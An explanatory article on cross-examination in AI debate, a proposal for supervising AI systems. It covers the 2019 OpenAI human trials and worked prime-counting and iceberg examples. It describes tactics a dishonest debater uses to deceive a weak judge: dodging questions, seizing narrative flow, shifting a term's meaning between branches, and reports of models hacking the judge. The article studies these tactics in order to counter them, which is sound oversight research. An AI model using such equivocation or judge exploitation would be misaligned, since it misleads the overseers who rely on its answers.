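# Cross-examination in AI debate: holding a debater to a definition and testing its claims against it

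## Debate, and the trouble with ambiguous claims

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Cross-examination is an addition to the method that dates from trials at OpenAI in 2019. In those trials, people stood in for the AI systems, and the debater with the worse answer kept escaping refutation by changing what a word meant.

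*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a plan to train the systems through this game by rewarding them according to the verdict. If the set-up favours honesty, this reinforcement learning may make them honest.

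Debate uses an opponent because a judge who cannot evaluate an answer can only reward how good it looks. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. A second physicist, paid for finding flaws in the first one's work, would make bluffing much riskier.

The hope for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. In their example, two debaters argue over where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. All the possible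 points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show a judge, and one debate follows a single path through it, in this case leaving out considerations such as the beaches and the February weather. If both debaters choose their strongest reply at every turn, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because a debater who knew of a fatal flaw elsewhere would have raised it.

### The 2019 trials at OpenAI

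Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving were the main researchers on the OpenAI project, which ran through the second half of 2019 with people in every role. Debaters who understood the subject stood in for highly capable AI systems. The honest debater defended the correct answer truthfully, while the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse answer using whatever would persuade. The game doesn't require anyone to lie, and both sides may give the same answer. Experimenters assign the roles so that a win for the dishonest debater exposes a fault in the rules.

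The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require a firm grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted questions that smart, attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right, with no simple, decisive argument for the answer. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because none of the debaters or experimenters could find a compelling explanation for the behaviour that videos plainly showed.

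Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be correct more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team had started with a softer test, in which debaters would alternate free-text statements of up to 350 characters and crowd workers would judge the transcripts. The researchers would then compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: judges' accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But a small statistical edge over those baselines would not have shown much. The team wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage that participants could feel, and the higher target was also quicker to test against.

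Free-text debates did not work reliably, even after the team switched to very smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The researchers based this on their own observation of the debates, which can reveal failures but can't reliably measure how common they are. They mostly saw dishonest debaters dodge questions by ignoring them or pretending not to understand, and the judge soon lost track of which objections had been answered. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater played for time by asking what "varying" meant and adding a new question, which left the honest debater with two things to answer. Barnes and colleagues describe this tactic as gaining control of the "narrative flow".

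A subtler tactic was to break the problem down the wrong way at the outset and then make claims that were individually true. If the dishonest debater did this compellingly, the honest one ended up criticizing a misleading breakdown and never got to offer a better one.

Barnes thought that more careful reading by the judges would not solve the problem, as she explained in 2021 to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. When two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't understand the problem cannot tell from close reading which mistake is real, though the physicists can. The procedure therefore has to draw on the debaters' knowledge of where the flaw is, but in free text a debater who knows where it is cannot make the opponent address it. Language-model judges can have a related weakness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports pairings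 in which the judge treated a critic's disagreement as evidence without checking it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) calls hacking the judge, or winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, the default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols unless something restricts the players.

### One round of a structured debate

Barnes and colleagues restricted the players. In the format they arrived at, a round goes like this:

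1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each argument consists of two to four subclaims that should jointly imply the debater's main claim, and the main claim and subclaims together must fit into 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters in total. An objection can attack a single subclaim, or it can attack the step from the subclaims to the main claim.
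3. The debater under attack concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument. Challenging an objection means being willing to let the whole debate turn on it.
4. One challenged objection, together with the claim it attacks, becomes the entire subject of the next round. This is recursion. One debater now defends the claim, the other defends the objection, and both build fresh arguments of two to four subclaims.
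5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches a depth limit, the judge steps in. The judge may read earlier rounds for context, but decides only whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. The winner of that narrow point wins the debate.

The judge also assumes that one of the two debaters never lies or misleads. The judge can therefore decide the debate by finding compelling evidence of one lie, without weighing two long cases against each other.

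One narrow final point can decide a debate about a much larger claim. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them fall in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob says which half, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and check whether that last number is prime, without counting the primes.

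The 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, as a conservative assumption. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a later rule under which a debater gives up a small part of its score to make the choice. An honest debater who knows of a real mistake regains those points when the debate reaches it, while a dishonest debater who keeps choosing objections to a sound argument loses points each time and finds no mistake. The rule assumes that the honest debater knows which objection to pursue. This isn't true for an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the error.

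### The ambiguity that recursion exposed

Structure made it harder to dodge a question. But it also cut arguments into pieces of 250 characters, and at that length debaters could not pin down concepts that the judge had never met. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion Y and argues:

(1) X is true.
(2) X implies Y.

X is a phrase with two reasonable readings, X1 and X2.

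| Reading of X | Is it true? | Does it imply Y? |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | Yes | No |
| X2 | No | Yes |

The argument needs one reading of X that is true and implies Y, and there isn't one. The honest debater can see this but must choose whether to object to (1), that X is true, or (2), that X implies Y. The debate then recurses on the chosen claim. If it is (1), the dishonest debater explains that X meant X1, which is true. If it is (2), the dishonest debater explains that X meant X2, which does imply Y. Either way, the judge hears a sensible explanation and rules correctly on the claim as now defined. A judge who looks back at the earlier round finds only the phrase X, which fits both explanations. The explanations conflict only when the two branches of the debate are compared, and the judge sees only one branch.

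Irving and colleagues had already measured, in a toy setting, how much a liar gains by not committing to an answer. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a judge, which was a small image classifier. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest side won 88.9% of games with six pixels. When the liar could change its answer during play and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest side won 74.4%. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The game uses no words, and the liar changes its claim rather than the meaning of a term, so these results don't indicate how large the effect would be in a verbal debate. They do show that a liar can win much less often when it has to commit to a false answer in advance, even if it chooses that answer.

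Barnes and colleagues compare the X1/X2 manoeuvre to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named after a type of medieval castle in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). The bailey, pleasant land that is hard to defend, stands for the bold doctrine an arguer wants people to accept. The motte is the tower, "the defensible but undesired position to which one retreats when hard pressed", as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Motte-and-Bailey Fallacy* (2023). X2 is the bailey and X1 is the motte. The fit is close but not perfect. Shackel's arguer retreats under pressure from the strong claim to the weak one, but the dishonest debater may have to move from weak to strong, because an objection to "X implies Y" calls for the strong reading. The debater also never has to return from the weak claim to the strong one, since the debate ends on whichever branch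 it entered.

Real phrases are worse than the scheme, because they have more than two readings. One of the team's problems involved an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The debaters needed to talk about "the displacement due to the iceberg", and each part of that expression turned out to be loose:

- "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with the air inside it, or the ice alone. On the second reading its mass does not change when the air escapes.
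- The displacement "due to" it can mean the volume of ice below the waterline. It can also mean the displacement that the weight of the ice causes, which is greater because it includes the volume of air below the waterline.
- "Weight" can mean the force the object exerts downwards, or its mass times gravity. These differ slightly, since the iceberg has a little buoyancy in air.
- What the iceberg displaces can be water, air or both.

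Any of these choices can decide whether a sentence containing the phrase is true. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but the displacement of the whole object, including the air, does not, and the spill depends on the whole object.

### Why the judge cannot simply demand clarity

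A rule that debaters lose for making vague statements would punish the honest debater as often as the dishonest one, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit, must explain the same unfamiliar concepts, and will inevitably say ambiguous things too. A longer limit would help only up to a point. Debate is meant for problems too big for the judge to evaluate whole, so it has to break them into pieces small enough to judge, and those pieces are often ambiguous without their original context.

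Asking for clarification looks more promising, and it works when a term has only two readings. The honest debater asks which one the opponent meant, then attacks the half of the argument that fails under that reading. But clarification isn't enough when nobody can disambiguate the term within the amount of text the judge can read, given every other term that also needs explaining. At least two readings then remain after any clarification, and the dishonest debater can still choose between them.

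The timing of a question about meaning also matters. If the honest debater asks it before choosing which half of the argument to attack, the exchange uses up the judge's attention. If the question comes afterwards, the dishonest debater already knows which half is under attack and can choose a meaning that protects it. The honest debater then has to explain that this meaning makes the other half fail, even though that half is no longer under discussion. In the iceberg case, this means telling the judge that the opponent earlier needed the total displaced water to increase, but is now defending only an increase in what the ice displaces. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations do not seem to work reliably in practice. They expect the problem to get much worse with harder concepts, since displacement is fairly easy.

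The honest debater needs the answer the opponent would have given before it knew where the attack would fall. Barnes told Filan that she first thought of making debaters list in advance every claim they would want to use, then letting them argue only by pointing to that list. She dropped the idea because no list could cover everything a hostile questioner might raise. A conversation with Chelsea Voss suggested a way around this. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the ambiguous statement. The questioning happens out of band (outside the transcript the judge reads), so the copy cannot know which half of the argument is under attack. If the copies answer consistently, the opponent is committed to that answer, and the honest debater can challenge whichever half of the argument it makes false. If they answer inconsistently, the honest debater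 can show the judge the contradiction.

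## Setting up the questioning: which copy answers, when, and what the judge sees

The rules that Barnes and colleagues published in 2020 let a debater question a copy of its opponent at any point in the debate. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The questioner chooses a piece of text from earlier in the debate. It can be a claim, an objection, or an answer from a previous cross-examination.
2. The questioner writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
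3. The question goes to a copy of the debater that wrote the text, as that debater was immediately after writing it.
4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. The questioner may repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example 10.
6. The questioner chooses which answer to exhibit, if any.

The transcript then shows the judge the question, the answer and who gave it. Under the detailed rules, this exhibit replaces the questioner's argument for that round, but the shorter summary of the rules lets a debater quote the exchange as part of an argument. A full question and answer come to 400 characters and an argument is limited to 250, so a debater quoting the exchange would need to keep both the question and the answer short. If the exhibit replaced the argument, a debater would use it only when the answer was more useful than anything else it could say.

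A debater can also follow up by asking about an earlier answer. The copy that answers the follow-up has seen the first question and its own reply, but nothing later from the main debate. The questioner can therefore ask a series of questions about a definition without using any of the judge's time.

Repeating a question makes sense because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so identical copies can give different answers. If copies give one particular answer more than half the time, the chance that none of ten independent copies gives it is less than one in a thousand. But asking ten times also gives the questioner ten chances to find an unrepresentative answer.

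### Why the copy must not know what followed

In the X1/X2 argument, a live opponent questioned after the objection can pick whichever reading protects the half under attack. A copy made just after the original argument hasn't seen the objection. If the opponent had one reading in mind, its copies can report it, but if it was keeping both open, each copy has to guess which one will be needed, and separate copies may guess differently. Barnes and colleagues rely on the copies' answers not depending on anything that happened between copying and asking. The copies must also be unable to communicate, or they could agree on a guess.

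The question is all a copy learns from the later debate, so its wording can reveal the questioner's plan. In the iceberg debate, the team suggested asking whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. A copy can tell from this that the phrase is under suspicion, but not which half of the argument the questioner wants to attack. It could tell which half if the question began "Since the spill depends on the total displacement..."

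A commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues preferred to question the live opponent, without rewinding. The commenter worried that whoever stands in for the earlier debater might predict how the debate would go and give the answer the live debater would need. Prediction brings no advantage if the questioner challenges the live opponent as soon as it suspects an ambiguity. The commenter accepted that the questioner might then have to abandon its current line of argument and start again on the other one, which would make the debate longer.

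A live opponent also remembers the question, so it knows what the questioner is probing and can write its later arguments around the answer it gave. If the questioner asks a copy instead, the live debater needn't learn anything until an exhibit appears in the transcript. The worry about prediction is serious, but how much it matters depends on when the questioner asks.

### Before the objections or after them

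In the team's illustration of the rules, the questioning happens after the debaters write their arguments and before they write their objections. The dishonest debater has made a claim about the number of primes "between 5 and 10", a phrase that may or may not include 5. The honest debater asks a copy to restate the phrase using <, > and =, and decides where to object after it gets the answer. The judge does not see this exchange at the time.

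The rules equally allow a question in round 3 about a phrase from round 1. The copy has no more information than it would have had earlier, so the delay doesn't help it evade. It can hurt the questioner, because the debate has followed one branch by then and will not go back for the other. Here is how the X1/X2 argument comes out if the copies answer consistently:

| The copy says X meant | Asked before objecting | Asked after objecting to "X is true" |
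|---|---|---|
| X1 (true, but does not imply Y) | Object to "X implies Y" | The answer agrees with the opponent's defence, and the faulty step is out of reach |
| X2 (false, but implies Y) | Object to "X is true" | The answer contradicts the opponent's defence, so exhibit it |

An early question leads to a good objection whichever answer comes back, but a late question helps only when the answer contradicts what the opponent has said since. The commenter's worry applies to late questions, because a copy that correctly predicts the line of attack can escape by giving the matching definition. It can't escape an early question this way, because the questioner chooses its line of attack based on the answer.

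There is still a case for asking late, because an early questioner has to foresee which phrases will matter. A single expression such as "the displacement due to the iceberg" has several ambiguous parts, and some ambiguities only become visible when the opponent starts explaining itself. By round 3 the questioner knows which phrase is in dispute and can ask about that one alone. If it could also predict in round 1 what the copies would say, it could choose the right branch without asking and save the question until it needed an answer to show the judge. Asking late therefore requires the questioner to know its opponent much better.

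### What the judge sees

Under the 2020 rules, the judge sees an answer only if a debater exhibits it. This is mainly to save reading time. Ten full exchanges on a single question come to 4,000 characters, as long as sixteen arguments, and the judge would learn nothing from most of them. An answer the judge never reads can still show the honest debater where to object.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version in which the human judge sees the answers. A model called Alice debates a copy of itself called Bob, and Bob can question Alice as it was two moves earlier. Hubinger refers readers to the OpenAI write-up for the full procedure, so he may have been simplifying it rather than proposing a change. If the judge saw all ten answers, a questioner could not hide the nine that didn't suit its case. But the judge would have to read and compare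 them all, and debate is supposed to spare the judge that kind of work.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes an arrangement closer to the 2020 rules, in which the whole exchange is recorded and debaters present the relevant parts to the judge. Keeping a complete record adds no work for the judge. If both debaters can read it, the one whose copies gave the answers can check whether the other has quoted those answers fairly.

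*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines cross-examination so that the judge, as well as both debaters, can query separate copies of either debater. The judge can also look up selected parts of the transcript without having to read all of it. This works well in a mathematical model, where the protocol specifies what to look up. A human judge who doesn't understand the subject would struggle to think of the question that would expose an ambiguity, which is why the 2020 rules leave the questioning to the debaters.

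Hubinger would also give the debaters transparency tools, which are methods for examining a model's internal workings. Together with cross-examination, these would let a debater inspect its opponent as it was at any earlier point in the debate and show the judge what it found. The judge would then have evidence about the earlier debater besides the copy's answers. Hubinger doubts that debaters would easily learn to use such tools, because they would need practice in catching deception, and that seems to require producing deceptive models.

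### Open questions or true-or-false propositions

The 2020 rules allow any question that fits the character limit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a narrower kind of question. The opponent, with its memory of the debate erased, is asked to commit to whether a proposition is true or false, and its answer is carried back into the debate.

True-or-false answers are easy to compare, even for a judge who knows nothing about the subject, while two free-text definitions may differ in wording and mean the same thing. Commenters on the work of Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem when discussing a version for human debaters, in which a partner stands in for the copy. If one person answers "dog" and the other "canine", someone has to decide whether the difference matters. One commenter proposed allowing only yes-or-no questions, with the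 questioner winning outright if the two answers differed. The same commenter recognized that a questioner could then win unfairly by asking something obscure and irrelevant on which two honest people might well disagree, like whether a falling tree makes a sound if no one hears it.

Another commenter pointed out that a pair of respondents could decide to always say yes. The suggested remedy was to reverse the question at random, so that one respondent is asked whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. This fails if the respondents can tell which version is reversed.

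The second commenter used a guessing game to illustrate a deeper objection to yes-or-no questions. One player thinks of a word and the other narrows it down by asking about its properties. A cheat can switch to a new word whenever the guesser gets close, as long as the new word fits every answer given so far. Yes-or-no questions may never expose the switch. The guesser can expose it by asking both the player and a partner, who has seen only the player's earlier notes, to name the word. This fails only if the word was already in the notes.

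A debater who uses an ambiguous phrase is in much the same position as the cheat. If the questioner asks whether X is true, a copy can say yes and mean X1, which leaves the phrase ambiguous. To settle the meaning, the questioner has to put a particular reading into the proposition, such as "'Displacement' in (3) counts the air: true or false?" The questioner must therefore already know the possible readings, and may need four questions for a phrase with four ambiguous parts. An open question can bring out a reading that the questioner hadn't considered. The team's examples fall between true-or-false and open questions. The prime question asks for a definition but restricts it to three signs, and the iceberg question offers a choice of two readings.

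True-or-false questions are better than open questions for building common ground. The judge assumes that at least one debater is honest, so the judge can accept any claim that both debaters accept. Barnes and colleagues note that cross-examination lets debaters make each other commit to such claims in advance, outside the main debate. The questioner needs a plain yes to a statement in its own words, and an open question would invite the other debater to reword it.

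Questions can be ambiguous too. A reply in the discussion of the write-up applies the same device to them, so the meaning of a debater's question depends on how a copy of that debater, made when it wrote the question, would explain it. The reply is more tentative about the question that opens the debate. A person asked that question, so its meaning has to depend on how that person would clarify it, and it isn't obvious whether the clarification should draw on things the person didn't know at the time.

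### Making the copy with a language model

Nobody can copy a person, so the human trials needed substitutes for this part of the rules. This part is easy to implement with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two methods: running several copies of the same model or, more efficiently, querying the same model with earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. The context is the text the model receives as input, so a model that keeps no other memory between queries cannot recall the removed messages.

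Suppose a debater argues that a museum will close if it stops charging for entry. The debater's first subclaim is that most of the museum's income comes from visitors. This is true if income from visitors includes what they spend in the shop and café, but false if it means ticket sales alone. In the second round, the honest debater wants to know which meaning its opponent used in the first.

| Text, in order (invented) | Live debater's context | Copy's context |
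|---|---|---|
| The question for debate, the rules, and the answer to defend | Present | Present |
| Its own first argument: "(1) Most of the museum's income comes from visitors. (2) If so, free entry will close it." | Present | Present |
| The opponent's first argument | Present | Removed |
| The opponent's objection to (2): the shop and café would still earn money | Present | Removed |
| The notice that round 2 will be about (2) | Present | Removed |
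| Its own reply in round 2: "income from visitors" meant ticket sales | Present | Removed |
| "In (1), does income from visitors mean tickets only, or shop and café spending too?" | Absent | Added |

The copy should not see the opponent's first argument either. That argument belongs to the same round, but the two debaters write at the same time, so the debater had not read it when it finished its own. If the debater wrote private notes before its argument, the copy should keep them, since the debater had them in view as it wrote and they may record which meaning it had in mind.

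How much of the debate the copy should see depends on the type of question. Under the 2020 rules, its transcript ends immediately after the statement under discussion. If every message were removed, the copy wouldn't see subclaim (1) and couldn't tell what the question referred to. Removing every message suits a proposition that the copy can judge true or false without knowing there was a debate, such as "Ticket sales bring in more than half of the museum's income". But the copy's answer then commits the debater only to a fact about the museum, and doesn't show what the debater meant by its phrase.

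Some theoretical papers use "cross-examination" for procedures that find a step to check, and they don't describe asking an earlier copy of a debater what a term meant. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater carries out a computation and the other either accepts it or points to an error. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debater makes a series of claims, and a cross-examiner accepts each one or stops the debate to dispute it. The judge then checks the disputed claim.

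### Predicting what the copy will say

Barnes and colleagues assume that the honest debater can predict the answers, because the two debaters are copies of each other and so each knows everything the other knows. The honest debater therefore knows what the dishonest debater's copies would answer or, if their answers would vary, how often they would give each one.

The assumption matters most when there is too much to ask about. The team's theoretical example is a computation whose intermediate states are too large to describe to the judge, so the honest debater can't ask about every detail in advance. For each detail, it predicts which value the copies would give more than half the time, and treats those values as if the opponent had written them down at the start. It follows the error from one round to the next until the dispute concerns a single step. If the opponent then states a value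 that differs from the predicted one, the honest debater asks copies from the start of the game about that value, repeating the question until it has a contradiction to show the judge. If its predictions were wrong, it may have followed the wrong branch long before it asked anything.

One commenter objected that identical models needn't know the same things. Suppose two copies of a person each receive a puzzle and race to finish first. Each would rationally spend all its time on its own puzzle, so neither would know what the other had discovered, even if it could see both puzzles and the other's entire thought process. Debaters are in a similar race, since the dishonest debater has a strong incentive to work out the details of its own argument and the honest debater has its own case to prepare.

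The reply was that the debaters could share activations as well as weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and two copies have the same ones. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing a particular text, and any work on the puzzle would be found in them. Both debaters would draw on the same computation if one model had two output heads or, more realistically, if one head were consulted twice. According to the reply, this detail is fairly uncertain, but less so than whether anything in this general direction would work.

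Sharing activations would answer part of the objection, because neither debater could then do all its thinking separately. But the sharing has to stop at the statement in question, because later activations reflect the rest of the debate and would make the copy's answer depend again on where the attack fell. Most current language models make this possible, because they process text from left to right and the activations for earlier text don't depend on what comes later. A harder problem arises if each debater separately writes out reasoning for itself before it speaks. The debaters then no longer share all their work, and the puzzle objection returns.

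A questioner that can't predict the answers can ask ten copies before objecting, get a rough idea of how they answer, and choose its objection accordingly. It must recognize which phrase is worth asking about, but it doesn't need to know in advance what its opponent meant by it.

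## Testing subclaims against a committed definition: two worked examples

After the copies answer, the honest debater substitutes their definition into the opponent's argument and looks for the step that fails. Barnes and colleagues work through two debates this way, one about counting primes, where there are few enough readings to check them all, and the iceberg debate, where the disputed phrase describes a physical quantity.

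### Counting the primes up to 20

The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. There are only 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), so its argument must have one prime too many somewhere. The honest debater follows the extra prime down through three rounds:

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection | Dishonest debater's subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 | 5 primes up to 10; 4 primes between 10 and 20 (reconstructed) |
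| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 | 3 primes up to 5 (reconstructed); 2 primes between 5 and 10 |
| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 | The judge decides at this point |

The subclaims marked "reconstructed" are the ones that make the totals add up.

The only mistake in round 1 is the claim of 5 primes up to 10. The count of 4 between 10 and 20 is right whether or not the range includes its endpoints, because neither 10 nor 20 is prime. In round 2, however, the dishonest debater splits the range at 5, which is prime, and can use the ambiguity of "between" to hide the extra prime. If the honest debater objects that there aren't 2 primes between 5 and 10, the dishonest debater can name 5 and 7, but if the objection is that the two subclaims count 5 twice, it can reply that "between" leaves 5 out.

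The phrase has four possible readings, depending on which endpoints it includes. To support the claim that there are 5 primes up to 10, a reading must make the count of 2 true and let the two subclaims add up to the main claim.

| "Between 5 and 10" means | Primes in the range | Is the count of 2 true? | Do the subclaims add up to the main claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5, at most 10 | 7 | No | Yes |
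| More than 5, less than 10 | 7 | No | Yes, because the missing number, 10, isn't prime |
| At least 5, at most 10 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, they count 5 twice |
| At least 5, less than 10 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, they count 5 twice |

No reading can pass both tests. If a reading made both subclaims true and also made them imply that there are 5 primes up to 10, there would be 5 primes up to 10, but there are only 4. An honest debater who knows that the main claim is false therefore knows, before listing any readings, that under each one either a subclaim is false or the subclaims don't imply the main claim. It needs the copy's answer to find out which step fails.

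This reasoning depends on the main claim having a fixed meaning. "5 primes up to 10" has one, but a physics problem may not. In later trials, Barnes and Christiano let debaters ask a "question-definer", a person who did not see the debate, what the wording of the original problem meant.

In the prime debate, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy defines it as more than 5 and at most 10. That leaves 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, of which only 7 is prime, so the subclaim is false. The honest debater objects to the subclaim, which becomes the subject of round 3.

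The honest debater still quotes the exchange in its argument, because a judge who takes "between" to include 5 would find two primes in the range and rule for the dishonest debater. The exchange is short enough to fit, and the judge has to check only five numbers. Waiting to see whether the opponent changes its definition would be risky in the last round, because both debaters write their arguments at the same time.

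If the copy had included 5 in the range, the count of 2 would have been true. Barnes and colleagues note that the honest debater would then have challenged the step from the subclaims to the main claim. It could have accepted both counts and objected that both include 5.

The later rules of Barnes and Christiano explicitly provide for this kind of objection. Each argument includes an extra question, which they call the meta-debate question: "given the questions and answers provided in this round ..." A debater whose opponent has made only true subclaims can choose this question for the next round and explain there why those subclaims don't support the conclusion. Without it, the debater would have to attack one of the subclaims even though all of them were true.

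The honest debater has to test a definition everywhere the term occurs, because the definition may contradict a subclaim the debater didn't ask about. Suppose the dishonest debater had written "3 primes between 0 and 5" instead of "3 primes up to 5", and a copy said that "between" always includes the lower endpoint but not the upper one. Then there would be 2 primes between 5 and 10, as claimed, and the two ranges would not overlap. But only 2 and 3 would lie between 0 and 5, so the honest debater should object to the count of 3.

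An honest argument can use the same vague word and pass the test. Suppose the honest debater supports its total of 4 with the subclaims "3 primes up to 5" and "1 prime between 5 and 10". If "between" leaves out 5, both subclaims are true and add up to 4. The honest debater's copies can give this definition whenever they are asked, so the dishonest debater has no false step to attack. Cross-examination can therefore distinguish the honest argument from the dishonest one, while a rule against vague statements would penalize both.

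### What the iceberg displaces

The dishonest debater's argument in the iceberg debate looks like this in numbered form (the numbering is a reconstruction that fits the references in the write-up):

(1) The water spills over. This is the main claim.
(2) When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower in the water.
(3) The iceberg's displacement increases.
(4) If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over.

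The 2019 rules let debaters refer to earlier text by number, and the judge can trust that each number stands for the exact words. This saves space and ties a question to one occurrence of a phrase. Honest debaters sometimes use a term in two senses, so a question that doesn't say which line it is about can make a legitimate change of meaning look like a contradiction. A commenter on the write-up gave the example of an *x* that is 2 in one line and 4 in another because someone squared it in between, and expected the context to make the meaning clear in such cases.

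Suppose the iceberg has 1,000 cm³ of ice weighing 900 g, and its bubble holds 200 cm³ of air below the waterline and 100 cm³ above it. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 900 cm³ of water both before and after the air escapes. At first, 700 cm³ of ice and 200 cm³ of air lie below the waterline. When the air escapes, water fills the space it leaves below the waterline, and the ice sinks until 900 cm³ of it is under water.

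| "The iceberg's displacement" means | Before | After | Is (3) true? | Is (4) true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice below the waterline | 700 cm³ | 900 cm³ | Yes | No, because the air below the waterline has gone |
| The ice and air below the waterline | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | No | Yes, if the tub is full |
| The water displaced by the weight of the ice | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | No | Yes, if the tub is full |

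The honest debater asks several copies whether the phrase in (3) refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only to the ice. It goes with the most common answer, and can then quote at least one copy that gave it.

**If the answer is only the ice,** then (2) and (3) are true and the honest debater should attack (4). The spill requires an increase in total displacement, but (3) now means only that more ice is under water. In the invented figures, the ice below the waterline increases by 200 cm³ and the air there decreases by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. If the dishonest debater defends (4) by saying that it had meant the total, the honest debater can quote the earlier answer.

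**If the answer is the ice and the air,** (3) is false, because the total stays at 900 cm³. Barnes and colleagues would have the honest debater attack (2) instead, by pointing out that the air escapes rather than sinking lower in the water. A judge can see this without knowing why floating objects displace their own weight.

Attacking (2) leaves a gap, though, because the copies said what "the iceberg" meant in (3). The dishonest debater could claim that in (2) it meant only the ice, which does sink lower. This change of meaning is hard to defend in the original wording, where a single sentence said that the iceberg sinks and "its" displacement increases, but splitting the sentence into numbered claims weakens that connection. The honest debater can restore it by asking another copy whether "the iceberg" in (2) includes the air. It can also attack (3) directly, which needs no further answer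 but requires more physics.

The question's wording also deals with the reading in the last row of the table. It specifies the volume below the waterline, so the copy only has to choose whether the air counts. If the copy picks either option, it can't easily say later that it meant the displacement caused by the ice's weight. If it rejects both and gives that meaning instead, it has still committed itself to a reading that makes (3) false.

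Barnes and colleagues expect the honest debater to win reliably whichever of the two answers it gets. They base this prediction on a worked example and don't report how many debates were won this way. The example does show why getting an answer makes the honest debater's job easier. The debater can then choose a branch where the opponent's own definition makes a step false, and it needs to explain only that step.

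### Choosing the question and the objection

The same procedure works for both examples:

1. **List the readings.** In both debates, the ambiguity comes down to whether something on the borderline counts, namely the number 5 or the air in the bubble.
2. **Find the step that each reading breaks.** If a reading seems to break nothing, either the honest debater has missed an error elsewhere or the opponent's claim is true on that reading.
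3. **Write a question that separates the readings.** The answer should show which step to attack, even if it leaves some of the meaning open.
4. **Ask before choosing an objection,** while every step is still open to attack.
5. **Attack a step that the answer breaks.** If it breaks several, choose the one that the judge can check with the least help. Make sure that the answer covers the wording of that step.
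6. **Keep the answer in reserve.** Exhibit it if the opponent departs from it. In the last round, also exhibit it if the judge might otherwise assume a different meaning.

Step 3 needs the most care. A question is good enough if, whatever the answer, there is at least one step that every remaining reading breaks. The honest debater can then attack that step without knowing which of those readings the opponent meant.

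"Between 5 and 10" has four readings, but one yes-or-no question is enough to identify the error: does the range include 5? If it does, the addition counts 5 twice under both remaining readings. If it doesn't, the count of 2 is false under both. Asking whether the range includes 10 wouldn't identify the error, because either answer leaves one reading where the count is false and another where the addition counts 5 twice.

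| Question to the copy about "2 primes between 5 and 10" | What the honest debater can do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | If yes, attack the addition. If no, attack the count. |
| What does "between 5 and 10" mean, using <, > and =? | Make the same choice, and quote a complete definition if necessary |
| Which 2 primes do you mean? | If 5 and 7, attack the addition. If the copy can't name two, attack the count. |
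| Does "between 5 and 10" include 10? | Nothing, because 5 may still be in or out |
| Are there 2 primes between 5 and 10? | Nothing, because "yes" only repeats the subclaim |
| What do you mean by "between"? | Perhaps nothing, because "in the range from 5 to 10" is just as vague |

Asking for the two primes also helps the honest debater convince even a judge who doesn't know what a prime is. To keep its count, the copy has to name 5 and 7. The honest debater can then ask for the 3 primes up to 5, and the copy has to name 2, 3 and 5. The judge can see that 5 is on both lists.

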